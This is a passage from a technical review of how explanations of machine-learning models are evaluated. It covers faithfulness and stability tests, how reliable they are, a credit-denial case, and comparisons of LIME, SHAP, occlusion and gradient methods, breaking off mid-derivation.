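The result is infidelity with its sign reversed, so it ranks every pair of explanations as the original test does. Shanklin and colleagues do the same for eight tests, including these five:

| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input after random changes | Score drops by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input after replacing random groups of features, all the same size | Drop tracks the group's total importance | Correlation |
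| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Input after removing more and more top-ranked regions | Score falls | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | Text without the selected words | Score falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Selected words alone | Score stays high | Single comparison |

AOPC and comprehensiveness use the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. The scheme does not cover tests that change the model, such as retraining it after removal.

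Changing only how a test alters the inputs can reverse its ranking of features, even for a simple linear model. Take f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 3). Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 2 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂, so x₂ looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead raises the output by an average of 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ looks more important. *Back to the Baseline* proves that, for linear models, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion get the best possible deletion score when the test replaces features with zero, while gradient saliency and SmoothGrad get it when the test adds noise.

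This reversal occurs because the two tests measure different properties of the model, both accurately. Replacing a feature with zero measures what it contributes compared with its absence, and adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to it. Hidden workings and erratic behavior on unusual inputs can't explain the reversal, because a linear model has neither.

### A case where the law helps to choose

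Someone has to justify the choices in a faithfulness test, and Shanklin and colleagues try to do so for credit denials. A US lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is a legal demand for faithfulness, but it does not specify a test.

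Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for models too complex to read, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It measures the difference in predicted risk, in log-odds, between the applicant and an approved reference profile, then uses Shapley values to divide that difference among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

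Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to picking the notice that scores best on a particular faithfulness test. The test's comparisons replace groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, and the groups are weighted by the Shapley formula. For each group, the assessment records how far the risk falls and what fraction of the factors named in the notice are in the group. The aggregation is the correlation between these two quantities. The paper examines two of the choices in this test, both in the comparisons.

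The setting supports a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. One of the regulator's example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with an outstanding borrower does this poorly. The Wells Fargo procedure permits a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

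The other choice is how to treat factors that act together, and the setting doesn't clearly favor one treatment. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default when both are present, but nothing separately. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the two interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had a wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

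Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Fixing one factor would leave the penalty in place, so neither would get any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking but don't provide a rule to replace it, and they leave the assessment and the aggregation to future work. So most of the test remains a matter of judgement, even with a statute, an official interpretation and a stated purpose.

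### How reliable are the tests?

Some disagreement has a less respectable source than a difference in meaning, because the tests can be inconsistent or faulty. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions on 10,000 photographs with four methods. For comparison, they added an edge detector that ignores the network. They then treated each photograph as a judge that ranks the methods, and measured how far the judges agreed:

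α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means every photograph produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for AOPC, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. For the correlation between importance scores and the effects of removing single pixels, α ranged from 0.04 to 0.18.

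One method may really be more faithful on some photographs and less faithful on others, so a low α doesn't necessarily mean the test is faulty. But a doctor or loan applicant usually has only one explanation, and when α is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether that explanation is faithful.

Tomsett and colleagues also found a disagreement that is harder to excuse when they ran AOPC in the usual order and then in reverse, removing the least important pixels first. If an explanation is good, removing the pixels it ranks lowest should barely change the score. The ranking of the methods flipped, and the edge detector came out among the best in the reverse test. Its maps give low importance to large flat areas of colour, and painting over a flat area removes little information whatever the network does. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and present the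 results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

Similar problems appear with tabular data. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) examined a test that perturbs the k most important features and measures how much the output changes. On a spam dataset, they used it to compare versions of integrated gradients with different baselines. One baseline came first for k up to 11, another for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k. With one type of noise, random scores beat one of the real explanations. There is no theoretical reason to prefer one k, so anyone who favours a particular explanation can look for a k at which it wins.

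The newest large comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It applied 13 explanation methods to four models that read documents such as forms and receipts. Across eight datasets, AOPC, sufficiency and several other faithfulness tests ranked the methods in much the same order. Sensitivity-N, which removes groups of features, correlated moderately with these tests (around 0.5 to 0.65). A version of Infidelity that uses noisy replacement values correlated with none of them and did not clearly separate the methods.

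Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity unreliable, and its failure to separate the methods supports this. The agreement among the other tests is weaker evidence that they are right, because most of them remove or replace features and measure how the output changes, so they could share an error. Occlusion, which explains predictions in the same way, ranked as the most faithful method overall.

### Do the tests recognise a bad explanation?

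Agreement between tests can't show which ones work, so some researchers run the tests on explanations whose quality they already know. Barr and colleagues started with correct explanations of a simple model and shuffled a growing share of them among the cases. A working test's scores should fall steadily as more explanations are mismatched. Only one of the three tests, a form of deletion test, showed this decline, and the test that depends on k was among those that didn't.

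Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found a more specific fault in a common test, which deletes everything an explanation selects and measures the change in output. They studied graph neural networks, which process points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An explanation of such a network's output selects the links that mattered. Imagine a long chain of points in which the output for the first point depends only on its link to the second. One explanation selects that link and another selects the whole chain. Both get the same score, even though the second includes irrelevant links, because deleting either selection removes the only link that matters.

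A variant that deletes selected links at random has the same weakness. On one dataset, explanations containing the top 30% of links scored 18 out of 100, and those containing the top 90% scored 21. Azzolin and colleagues' replacement deletes a fixed number of links, so adding irrelevant links to an explanation makes the test less likely to delete a relevant one. Under this test, the smaller explanations scored 54 and the larger ones 34.

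They also proved that two tests of the same general form can disagree by as much as the scale allows if they permit different alterations to the graph. Their experiments support this less strongly. Changing the alterations changed the ranking of three models, but the models that swapped places differed by no more than the variation between training runs.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) report in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that these self-explaining graph networks can fail in a worse way, by predicting as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers. Most faithfulness tests can miss this failure.

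The harshest verdict comes from Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), who concluded in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that current tests are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They trained decision trees, which anyone can read, on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. For each prediction, they marked the pixels that the tree had checked and weighted each one by how well its split had separated the training data. They considered these explanations perfect, so any working test should have given them a perfect score. They tried four tests, including AOPC and infidelity, and the best was off by 30%.

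This goes further than the experiment allows. A list of the pixels that a tree checked accurately describes its path, but infidelity measures whether the scores predict changes in the output, which the weights were never meant to do. In the film review, for example, giving all the credit to "nice" identifies the right rule but does badly on infidelity when a tester removes one word at a time. Part of the 30% may therefore come from a mismatch between the explanation and the test, and the experiment can't separate this from error.

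Tests of the reasoning that language models write out before an answer have a similar problem. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a way to create test cases with known reasons by editing the facts stored in a model. One version treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Both give the same answer to a question about Paris, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one version is unfaithful to the other. A working test should score the matching explanation higher. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that prominent tests often do no better than random on such checks.

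*Two Regimes* compares a test with human labels. The test scored reasoning labelled faithful above reasoning labelled unfaithful about 35% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human labels are a questionable standard for faithfulness, but a result this far below chance still needs an explanation. The likely reason is redundancy, as with word A. A model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again after a tester removes some steps, so those steps look unimportant.

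### One relation or several properties?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single relation, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but that its general definition is incomplete. An explanation must make a definite claim to be accurate, and a highlighted word alone doesn't make one. It could mean that the model needed the word to produce its output or that the word was enough to produce it. Once the explanation's use settles which meaning applies, the explanation is either accurate or not. On this view, the tests disagree because they complete the definition differently, though they all check explanations against the model's output on the inputs they compare.

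Alternatively, "faithfulness" may be one name for several properties. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) takes this view of language models' written reasoning and calls faithfulness "a family of related constructs". It recommends that researchers report faithfulness as a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, since the figure depends on how strict a classifier they use to judge the reasoning. Tomsett and colleagues also inferred from the weak correlations between their tests that the tests were not necessarily measuring the same thing.

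The single-relation view works well for the tests that Shanklin and colleagues examine. The linear model is the clearest case, because the two rankings accurately describe different things about the same weights. But these tests share a standard partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them. Their scheme admits only tests that compare the model's outputs on different inputs. This excludes retraining after removal, which measures what information the data contain, and weight randomisation, which checks whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. One could also require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, which can differ between models with identical outputs. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this requirement would be a rival conception of faithfulness. Across the whole field, then, faithfulness is better described as several properties, though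 the largest group of tests fits the description of one incomplete relation.

On the single-relation view, someone comparing methods should first decide what the explanation has to tell its reader, then use a test that checks exactly that. A bad result on a different test does not count against the method. If faithfulness is several properties, a comparison should report results for each property under its own name instead of calling one method "the most faithful", because a method can be the best at finding words that are sufficient for the model's prediction and the worst at finding words that are necessary for it.

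Both views count against averaging a method's ranks over all the faithfulness tests, as Saifullah and colleagues do for their overall ranking. The average depends on which tests are included, and five versions of deletion will outweigh one version of any other test. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different tests and reporting where they disagree. This protects well against a faulty test, as long as nobody assumes the majority result is correct.

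Some tests are wrong under any sensible definition of faithfulness, such as one that rates an explanation just as highly after someone pads it with irrelevant links. Before trusting a test, a researcher can therefore run it on random scores, shuffled explanations and padded ones, and reject it if it doesn't rate them lower than the original explanations.

A researcher choosing among the remaining tests should start from the claim that readers are meant to believe. "Your application would have passed with a lower balance" should be tested by changing the balance to a realistic lower value, while "These three words are enough for the model to flag a message" needs a test of sufficiency. The researcher should fix the replacement values and the number of features before seeing how the methods rank, and publish them with the result. Azzolin and colleagues point out that a bank could otherwise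 choose settings that make its explanations look better, without disclosing them.

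## How is stability measured, and which methods are stable?

A claim that an explanation is stable is incomplete until it names what changed. Researchers have tested four kinds of change:

- Random noise: the tester adds small random amounts to the input and compares the explanations of the noisy copies with the original explanation.
- A worst-case change: the tester searches the inputs near the original for the one whose explanation differs most. Attackers can use the same kind of search to distort a gradient explanation on purpose.
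- The method's own sampling and settings: the input and the model stay fixed while the tester changes, for example, LIME's random seed or the size of the patch that occlusion covers.
- Retraining: the tester trains the model again, as Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, did with different parts of the training data, and explains the same input with each version.

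A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Measuring the change

For changes to the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. It is the largest ratio, among nearby inputs, of the change in the explanation to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here φ(x) is the list of importance scores for input x, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. Their 2018 papers print "argmax" instead of "max". Argmax would return the neighbour with the largest ratio, but they use the ratio itself.

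Some data, such as yes-or-no answers on a form, have no meaningful in-between values. For these, a finite-sample version takes the same maximum over only the dataset examples within ε of x. This is a weaker test because it checks far fewer neighbours.

Yeh and colleagues proposed max-sensitivity, which drops the division and records the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

SENS(x) = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

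Two other common measures ignore the sizes of the scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all n features. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common.

A small example shows how the four measures differ. Suppose an explanation of a loan decision scores income, debt, savings and account age, and the application has only two neighbours within a distance of 0.1:

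| Input | Distance | Scores | Change in scores | Change ÷ distance | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Neighbour A | 0.02 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Neighbour B | 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 50% |

Neighbour A gives the local Lipschitz estimate of 10, and neighbour B gives the max-sensitivity of 0.5. If B were a real application in the dataset and A were not, the finite-sample estimate would be 5. The rank correlation is the same for both neighbours, because each swaps one pair of adjacent features. But only B changes the top two features, which are probably what the applicant would read.

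Dividing the change in an explanation by the distance between inputs can give arbitrarily large values for gradient explanations of ReLU networks. The one-variable model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. At x = 0.999, a neighbour just past 1 is about 0.001 away, so the ratio is about 1,000. At x = 0.9999 it is about 10,000, and it grows without limit as x approaches 1. Max-sensitivity is 1 in every case. Yeh and colleagues prefer it partly for this reason, and because a tester can estimate it from random samples. But it treats a sudden jump and a gradual change of the same size alike. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a limit on max-sensitivity does not require the explanation to be continuous.

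### The 2018 robustness study

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the local Lipschitz estimate to compare seven methods: LIME, SHAP, gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They searched for the worst neighbour within a radius of 0.1. This search is hard because most explanation methods can't be differentiated from end to end, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on the results of earlier ones. Each search was limited to 200 explanations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run.

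They first tested LIME and SHAP on a two-dimensional artificial dataset. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a two-layer neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. The researchers then ran both methods on random forests trained on standard tabular datasets. In the Boston housing data, they found two nearly identical examples with considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, a dataset of mostly categorical features about criminal defendants, they used the finite-sample version on about 600 test cases.

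The researchers also compared the other methods on images. They took a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, and made three copies with random noise. The classifier's probability for the digit barely changed, but all the explanations did, and those from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically. LIME was also the most sensitive method in a search for worst-case changes across 100 digits. It scores whole patches of an image and keeps only a few of them, so a slight change in the input can add or remove an entire patch.

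The search took so much computation on full-sized photographs that it was run on only a few. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, it found an altered version that looks almost identical to the original. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient saliency map changed markedly.

This study found that LIME and other perturbation-based methods, which alter the input and watch the output, were less stable overall than gradient-based ones. It is nevertheless often cited as evidence against gradient explanations, and its mastiff example is a good reason to distrust a single saliency map. The unequal search budgets don't explain the difference in stability. LIME and SHAP had the smaller budget, which probably made them look more stable than they are, because a search that stops early can miss the worst neighbour.

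The ranking has two other weaknesses. First, LIME draws random samples, so its explanation of the same input can change from run to run. When two inputs are very close, dividing that change by the distance between them produces a large ratio even if the difference in input had no effect. The paper does not mention fixing the random seed. Second, the methods express their scores on different scales. If one method's scores are typically ten times larger than another's, its Lipschitz estimate will tend to be ten times larger too. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* gives this as a reason the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity are hard to compare across methods.

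### Later comparisons disagree

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the opposite ranking. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies methods that remove features and measure how the output changes, including occlusion, SHAP and LIME. It assumes that the model is Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs for two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, so it can change by at most 2L times that distance. Across d features, the whole explanation can change by at most 2√d × L times the distance. The same limit applies to exact Shapley values if the method replaces removed features with fixed values or with values drawn independently of the remaining features.

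Gradient explanations have no such guarantee. In the one-variable model above, where L is 1, occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives the feature a score of f(x), which changes gradually, while the gradient jumps from 1 to 0.

This result is compatible with the 2018 findings because the limit is loose. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its explanation could change by up to 56L times the distance. The main theorems also assume exact calculation, whereas LIME and SHAP usually rely on samples. LIME's limit also depends on its settings.

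Yeh and colleagues found SHAP more stable than the gradient methods. Its max-sensitivity was 0.35 on MNIST, compared with 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for gradient times input. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.93, 1.08 and 1.15. They estimated the maximum from random samples instead of searching for the worst case.

LIME was the most stable method in the largest recent comparison on tables. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of three types of model on 32 datasets, with 20 small random changes per input. It grouped the results by model accuracy, and in one high-accuracy group the average change in the explanation was 0.181 for LIME, 0.641 for feature ablation (occlusion applied to table columns) and 1.362 for Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model.

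These figures are rough. In the same group, LIME's average for the largest change was 0.172, lower than its average for the typical change, which is impossible if both come from the same altered inputs on the same scale. Kernel SHAP also used only 200 samples per explanation, for datasets averaging 93 features, so much of the change in its explanations may be sampling noise.

LIME's scores were stable but not faithful. Their correlation with the effects of removing features was 0.13 in this group, compared with 0.28 for Kernel SHAP and 0.82 for feature ablation. This test favours occlusion, which inflates the figure for feature ablation. Even so, a method can look stable partly because its scores respond weakly to the model.

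### Rerunning a method and changing its settings

Explanations can also change when the input stays the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the settings of popular methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. Changing only the random seed often changed LIME's heat maps.

Occlusion has no randomness, but its heat maps depend on the chosen patch size. Bansal and colleagues showed a network two images of a tennis ball on a black background, with the ball 84 pixels wide in one and 19 pixels wide in the other. With patches up to 29 pixels wide, the heat map for the large ball was blank, because covering a small part of the ball hardly changed the prediction. For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. Someone who doesn't know the object's size in advance can't tell which patch size is right.

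Small changes to a setting can also affect the results. When the researchers changed the size of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel, the heat maps looked almost the same, but a score for how well they located the object varied by about 10%. Averages over a dataset hide much of this variation. For example, the average score on the insertion test varied 130 times less with LIME's seed than with the number of patches LIME used. A researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that the seed had little effect, even though changing it gave individual users different explanations.

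Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much of a ranking survives reruns. They run a method 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a spread of scores, and then calculate how far the spreads of different features overlap. Their distance is 0 for identical spreads and 1 for spreads that don't overlap. If the scores follow bell curves with equal standard deviations σ and averages that differ by Δ, the distance is

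d = (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), with z = Δ/(2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose two features have average scores of 0.5 and 0.4. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the distance is 0.81, and with 0.025 it is 0.98. Conti and colleagues require at least 0.9 and count how many features, starting from the top of the ranking, are this well separated.

In Conti and colleagues' tests on four tabular datasets, SHAP was generally more stable than LIME. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. Conti and colleagues attribute this to the large number of samples, so SHAP's good result depends on how many samples it uses. DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction, was the least stable of the three methods and was sometimes close to a random ranking.

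| Study | What changed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Input, worst case | LIME least stable; gradient methods more stable |
| Yeh and colleagues | Input, largest of many random changes | SHAP more stable than integrated gradients and gradient times input |
| Pereira and colleagues | Input, small random changes | LIME most stable; Kernel SHAP least |
| Conti and colleagues | Random samples within the method | SHAP most stable; DiCE least |

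No method is the most stable in general, but the evidence supports checking LIME and sampled versions of SHAP for sampling noise before attributing a change in the explanation to a change in the input. A tester can run the method several times on the unchanged input and use the variation as a baseline. Gradient saliency doesn't need this check because it gives the same result every time for a fixed model and input.

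### What counts as a similar input?

The model can also cause instability. Bansal and colleagues added noise to photographs and compared the gradient maps before and after. For networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, the rank correlation between the maps was about 36 times higher than for ordinary networks. The explanation method was the same, so the difference came from the models. Researchers who don't account for this when testing stability may attribute instability to the explanation method when it comes from the model.

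Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to prevent this by redefining which inputs count as similar. They point out that inputs can look alike to a person but not be similar for the model. In one of their examples, slight random noise made a network misclassify about half of the copies of an image, and a little more noise raised this to 85%. Explanations for the misclassified copies ought to differ from the original's, because the predictions differ.

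Under their definition, an input x′ is similar to x if it is close to x and the model gives it nearly the same logit F for the class it predicted for x. A logit is the raw score for a class before the network converts it into a probability. The conditions are

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ

Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the average distance between the explanation of an input x and the explanations of inputs for which the model gives similar outputs. To find these inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network for each image, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other can't distinguish from real ones. They train it on about 1,500 copies of the original image and add penalties that depend on the logit and the predicted class.

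Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one accurate network and one poor network, which they stopped training after one or two passes through the data. OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks. An older sensitivity measure changed the order. On the colour photographs, it ranked integrated gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the poor one. The researchers take OSR's consistency as evidence that it measures the explanation method and not the quality of the model.

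The redefinition corrects an error, since a test should not penalise an explanation for changing along with the prediction. The explanations in the 2018 examples still count as unstable, because the probabilities for the noisy digit and the mastiff hardly changed.

OSR doesn't fully separate the method from the model, because a model can reach nearly the same output by a different rule, as the film-review model could without "nice". OSR would then penalise a faithful explanation for changing. The outputs also aren't always very similar. Kiourti and colleagues allow the predicted class's logit to differ by up to δ, which they set at 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of that class by about 148. Their training penalty also seems to conflict with their definition. As printed, it penalises images whose logit has fallen by less than δ, which the definition allows.

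The ranking may also have stayed constant because OSR uses raw distances, which make a method whose scores are always small look robust on both the accurate network and the poor one. Rescaling every explanation to the same length before comparing them would help test this. OSR is a better test than one that ignores the prediction, but the evidence doesn't show that it isolates the effect of the explanation method.

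Conti and colleagues describe a more direct measure, by Agarwal and colleagues, that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal representation of the input. An explanation can change a lot and still count as stable if the representation also changes a lot. The measure requires access to the model's internals and a choice of which layer to compare.

Similarity is even harder to define for text. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats any two texts with the same label as similar. It averages the cosine similarity of their SHAP scores, where 1 means the scores point in the same direction. BERT scored only 0.11 on sentences from film reviews, but two positive reviews may praise different things in different words, so their explanations should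 differ. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered the average by 9 to 14% for BERT and a related network, RoBERTa. The drop doesn't show how much any one explanation changed, because the paper compares the averages before and after the replacement, not each text with its own paraphrase.

### Why no stability score is good enough by itself

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of their Lipschitz estimate is ideal, and they use it only to compare methods. The estimate depends partly on units. If a tester measures pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every distance between images becomes 255 times larger. Occlusion scores stay the same, so the estimate becomes 255 times smaller. The right value also depends on the model. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so any instability in a gradient explanation of it would be an error. But if a model has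 sharp boundaries, its explanations need to change sharply too. Rank-based measures avoid the units problem but still need a threshold. Conti and colleagues say that no threshold is best for every use, and that a medical use may call for a stricter one than exploratory work.

A perfect stability score also doesn't show that an explanation is good. A program that gives every loan applicant the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, whatever the model does, explains nothing about the model, just like the heat map that is always red. Yet its local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and OSR are all 0, its rank correlation is 1 and its top-k overlap is 100%. Conti and colleagues' measure would also give it a perfect result.

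Real methods can move towards this extreme. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, modify integrated gradients so that noisy gradients have less influence. At each step from the baseline to the input, they divide the change in the model's output among the features using the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and τ is a setting. A larger τ makes the weights more equal. Suppose two features have gradients of 2 and 1, and a slight change in the input swaps them. With τ = 3, the weights go from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.27 and 0.73. With τ = 300, they go from 0.5025 and 0.4975 to the reverse. The distance between the explanations is about 90 times smaller in the second case, yet the ranking has flipped in both.

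Myana and colleagues acknowledge that a large τ makes it harder to tell features apart, and they usually set it at 3. They report that their method was about 47 times more stable than the next best, on average, and about 24% better at locating objects. The better localisation suggests that its maps are not empty. On the faithfulness tests it did about as well as its strongest rivals, but those tests use only the order of the features, so they can't detect scores that have become nearly equal. A test that uses the sizes of the scores, such as infidelity, would better show whether a method has become stable by making its scores nearly equal.

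## Why do gradient explanations change under small noise, and is that a fault?

Gradient saliency has no random seed and no patch size, so it avoids two sources of instability that affect LIME and occlusion. The main criticism of it is that a gradient describes the model at one point, and a neighbouring point with almost the same output can have a very different gradient.

A function of one variable is enough to demonstrate this:

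f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

Its graph looks like a straight line with a slope of 1, but a ripple 0.01 high runs along it. The derivative is

f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x)

which is 11 at x = 0 and about −9 at x = 0.00314. Between these two points the output moves by only 0.003. Someone who took the first gradient as an explanation would conclude that raising x raises the output steeply, and someone who took the second would conclude the opposite. The ripple barely affects the output because it is so low. It dominates the derivative because it is fast: its greatest steepness is its height times its frequency, 0.01 × 1000 = 10.

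The ranking of features can change too. Suppose the model also adds 5 times a second feature. At x = 0 the gradient is 11 for x and 5 for the second feature, so x ranks first. At x = 0.00157 it is 1 for x and still 5 for the second feature, so the order reverses.

Nobody would design a network with a ripple like this, but training might produce one.

### How much the maps change

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested how small pixel changes affect explanations for 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, had classified correctly. They tested gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. In the random test, they raised or lowered each pixel at random by a fixed amount ε. In the adversarial tests, they searched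 for changes of at most ε per pixel that would distort the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They searched separately for changes that would lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels, move the explanation map's centre of mass, or raise the scores inside a region they had chosen.

Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255. Random changes of size 8, about 3% of that range, disturbed all three methods. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. The adversarial searches changed the explanations far more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one search moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

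The 30% figure makes the change look larger than it is. A photograph at the usual resolution has about 50,000 pixels, so the top 1,000 are the top 2%, and two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top pixels. A pixel also drops off the list if its importance shifts to the pixel beside it, a change that a person looking at the map would not notice. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues remark that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, although small patches within them were sensitive. The random test is therefore evidence against trusting the fine detail of a map, but only the adversarial tests moved the whole highlighted area.

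Bansal and colleagues found that the rank correlation under noise was about 36 times higher for attack-resistant networks than for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for ordinary networks can't have been much above 0.03, which means the order of the pixels after the noise was almost unrelated to the order before it. This measure, too, exaggerates the change a viewer would see, because it counts every pixel, including tens of thousands of unimportant ones whose order hardly matters.

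Coarser maps change less under noise. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network and produces a blurry map of regions instead of a score for each pixel. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of networks that diagnose malaria from images, added noise and measured the correlation between the Grad-CAM maps before and after. The correlation stayed above 90% under mild noise and fell under heavier noise, roughly in step with the networks' confidence. A good explanation should behave this way, because a large change in the prediction should change the explanation.

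Most of the older evidence comes from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of an image. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on eight networks, most of them vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across them. The table gives the max-sensitivity (the largest change in the explanation), averaged over 1,000 photographs. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

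| Network | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| ViT-B/16 (every patch exchanges with every other) | 2.69 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Swin-B (exchange within local windows) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| PVT-v2 (exchange with a condensed set of patches) | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 1.79 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (a cheaper form of exchange) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.27 |

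On ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer, gradient saliency was 3.5 times as unstable as on ResNet-50. It was also less stable than LIME, though it was more stable than LIME on the other seven networks. On several transformers, it was nearly as stable as on ResNet-50. So newer designs haven't eliminated the problem, but it isn't a general property of transformers.

The size of the ViT figure is uncertain. Nishankar and colleagues used only three altered copies per image and one random seed, and a few extreme images can dominate their averages. When they reran one method, a variant of Grad-CAM, on ViT-B/16, the mean was 18.1 and the median only 2.0. The networks also differ in size, so their design may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, *DAVE* (2026) also describes unstable pixel-level explanations of vision transformers, attributes them partly to artefacts of the architecture,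 and calls stable, high-resolution explanation of these networks an open challenge.

### Curvature and the number of inputs

The mathematics behind the instability starts from a standard approximation. If the input x moves by a small amount δ, the gradient of the score S changes by roughly

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

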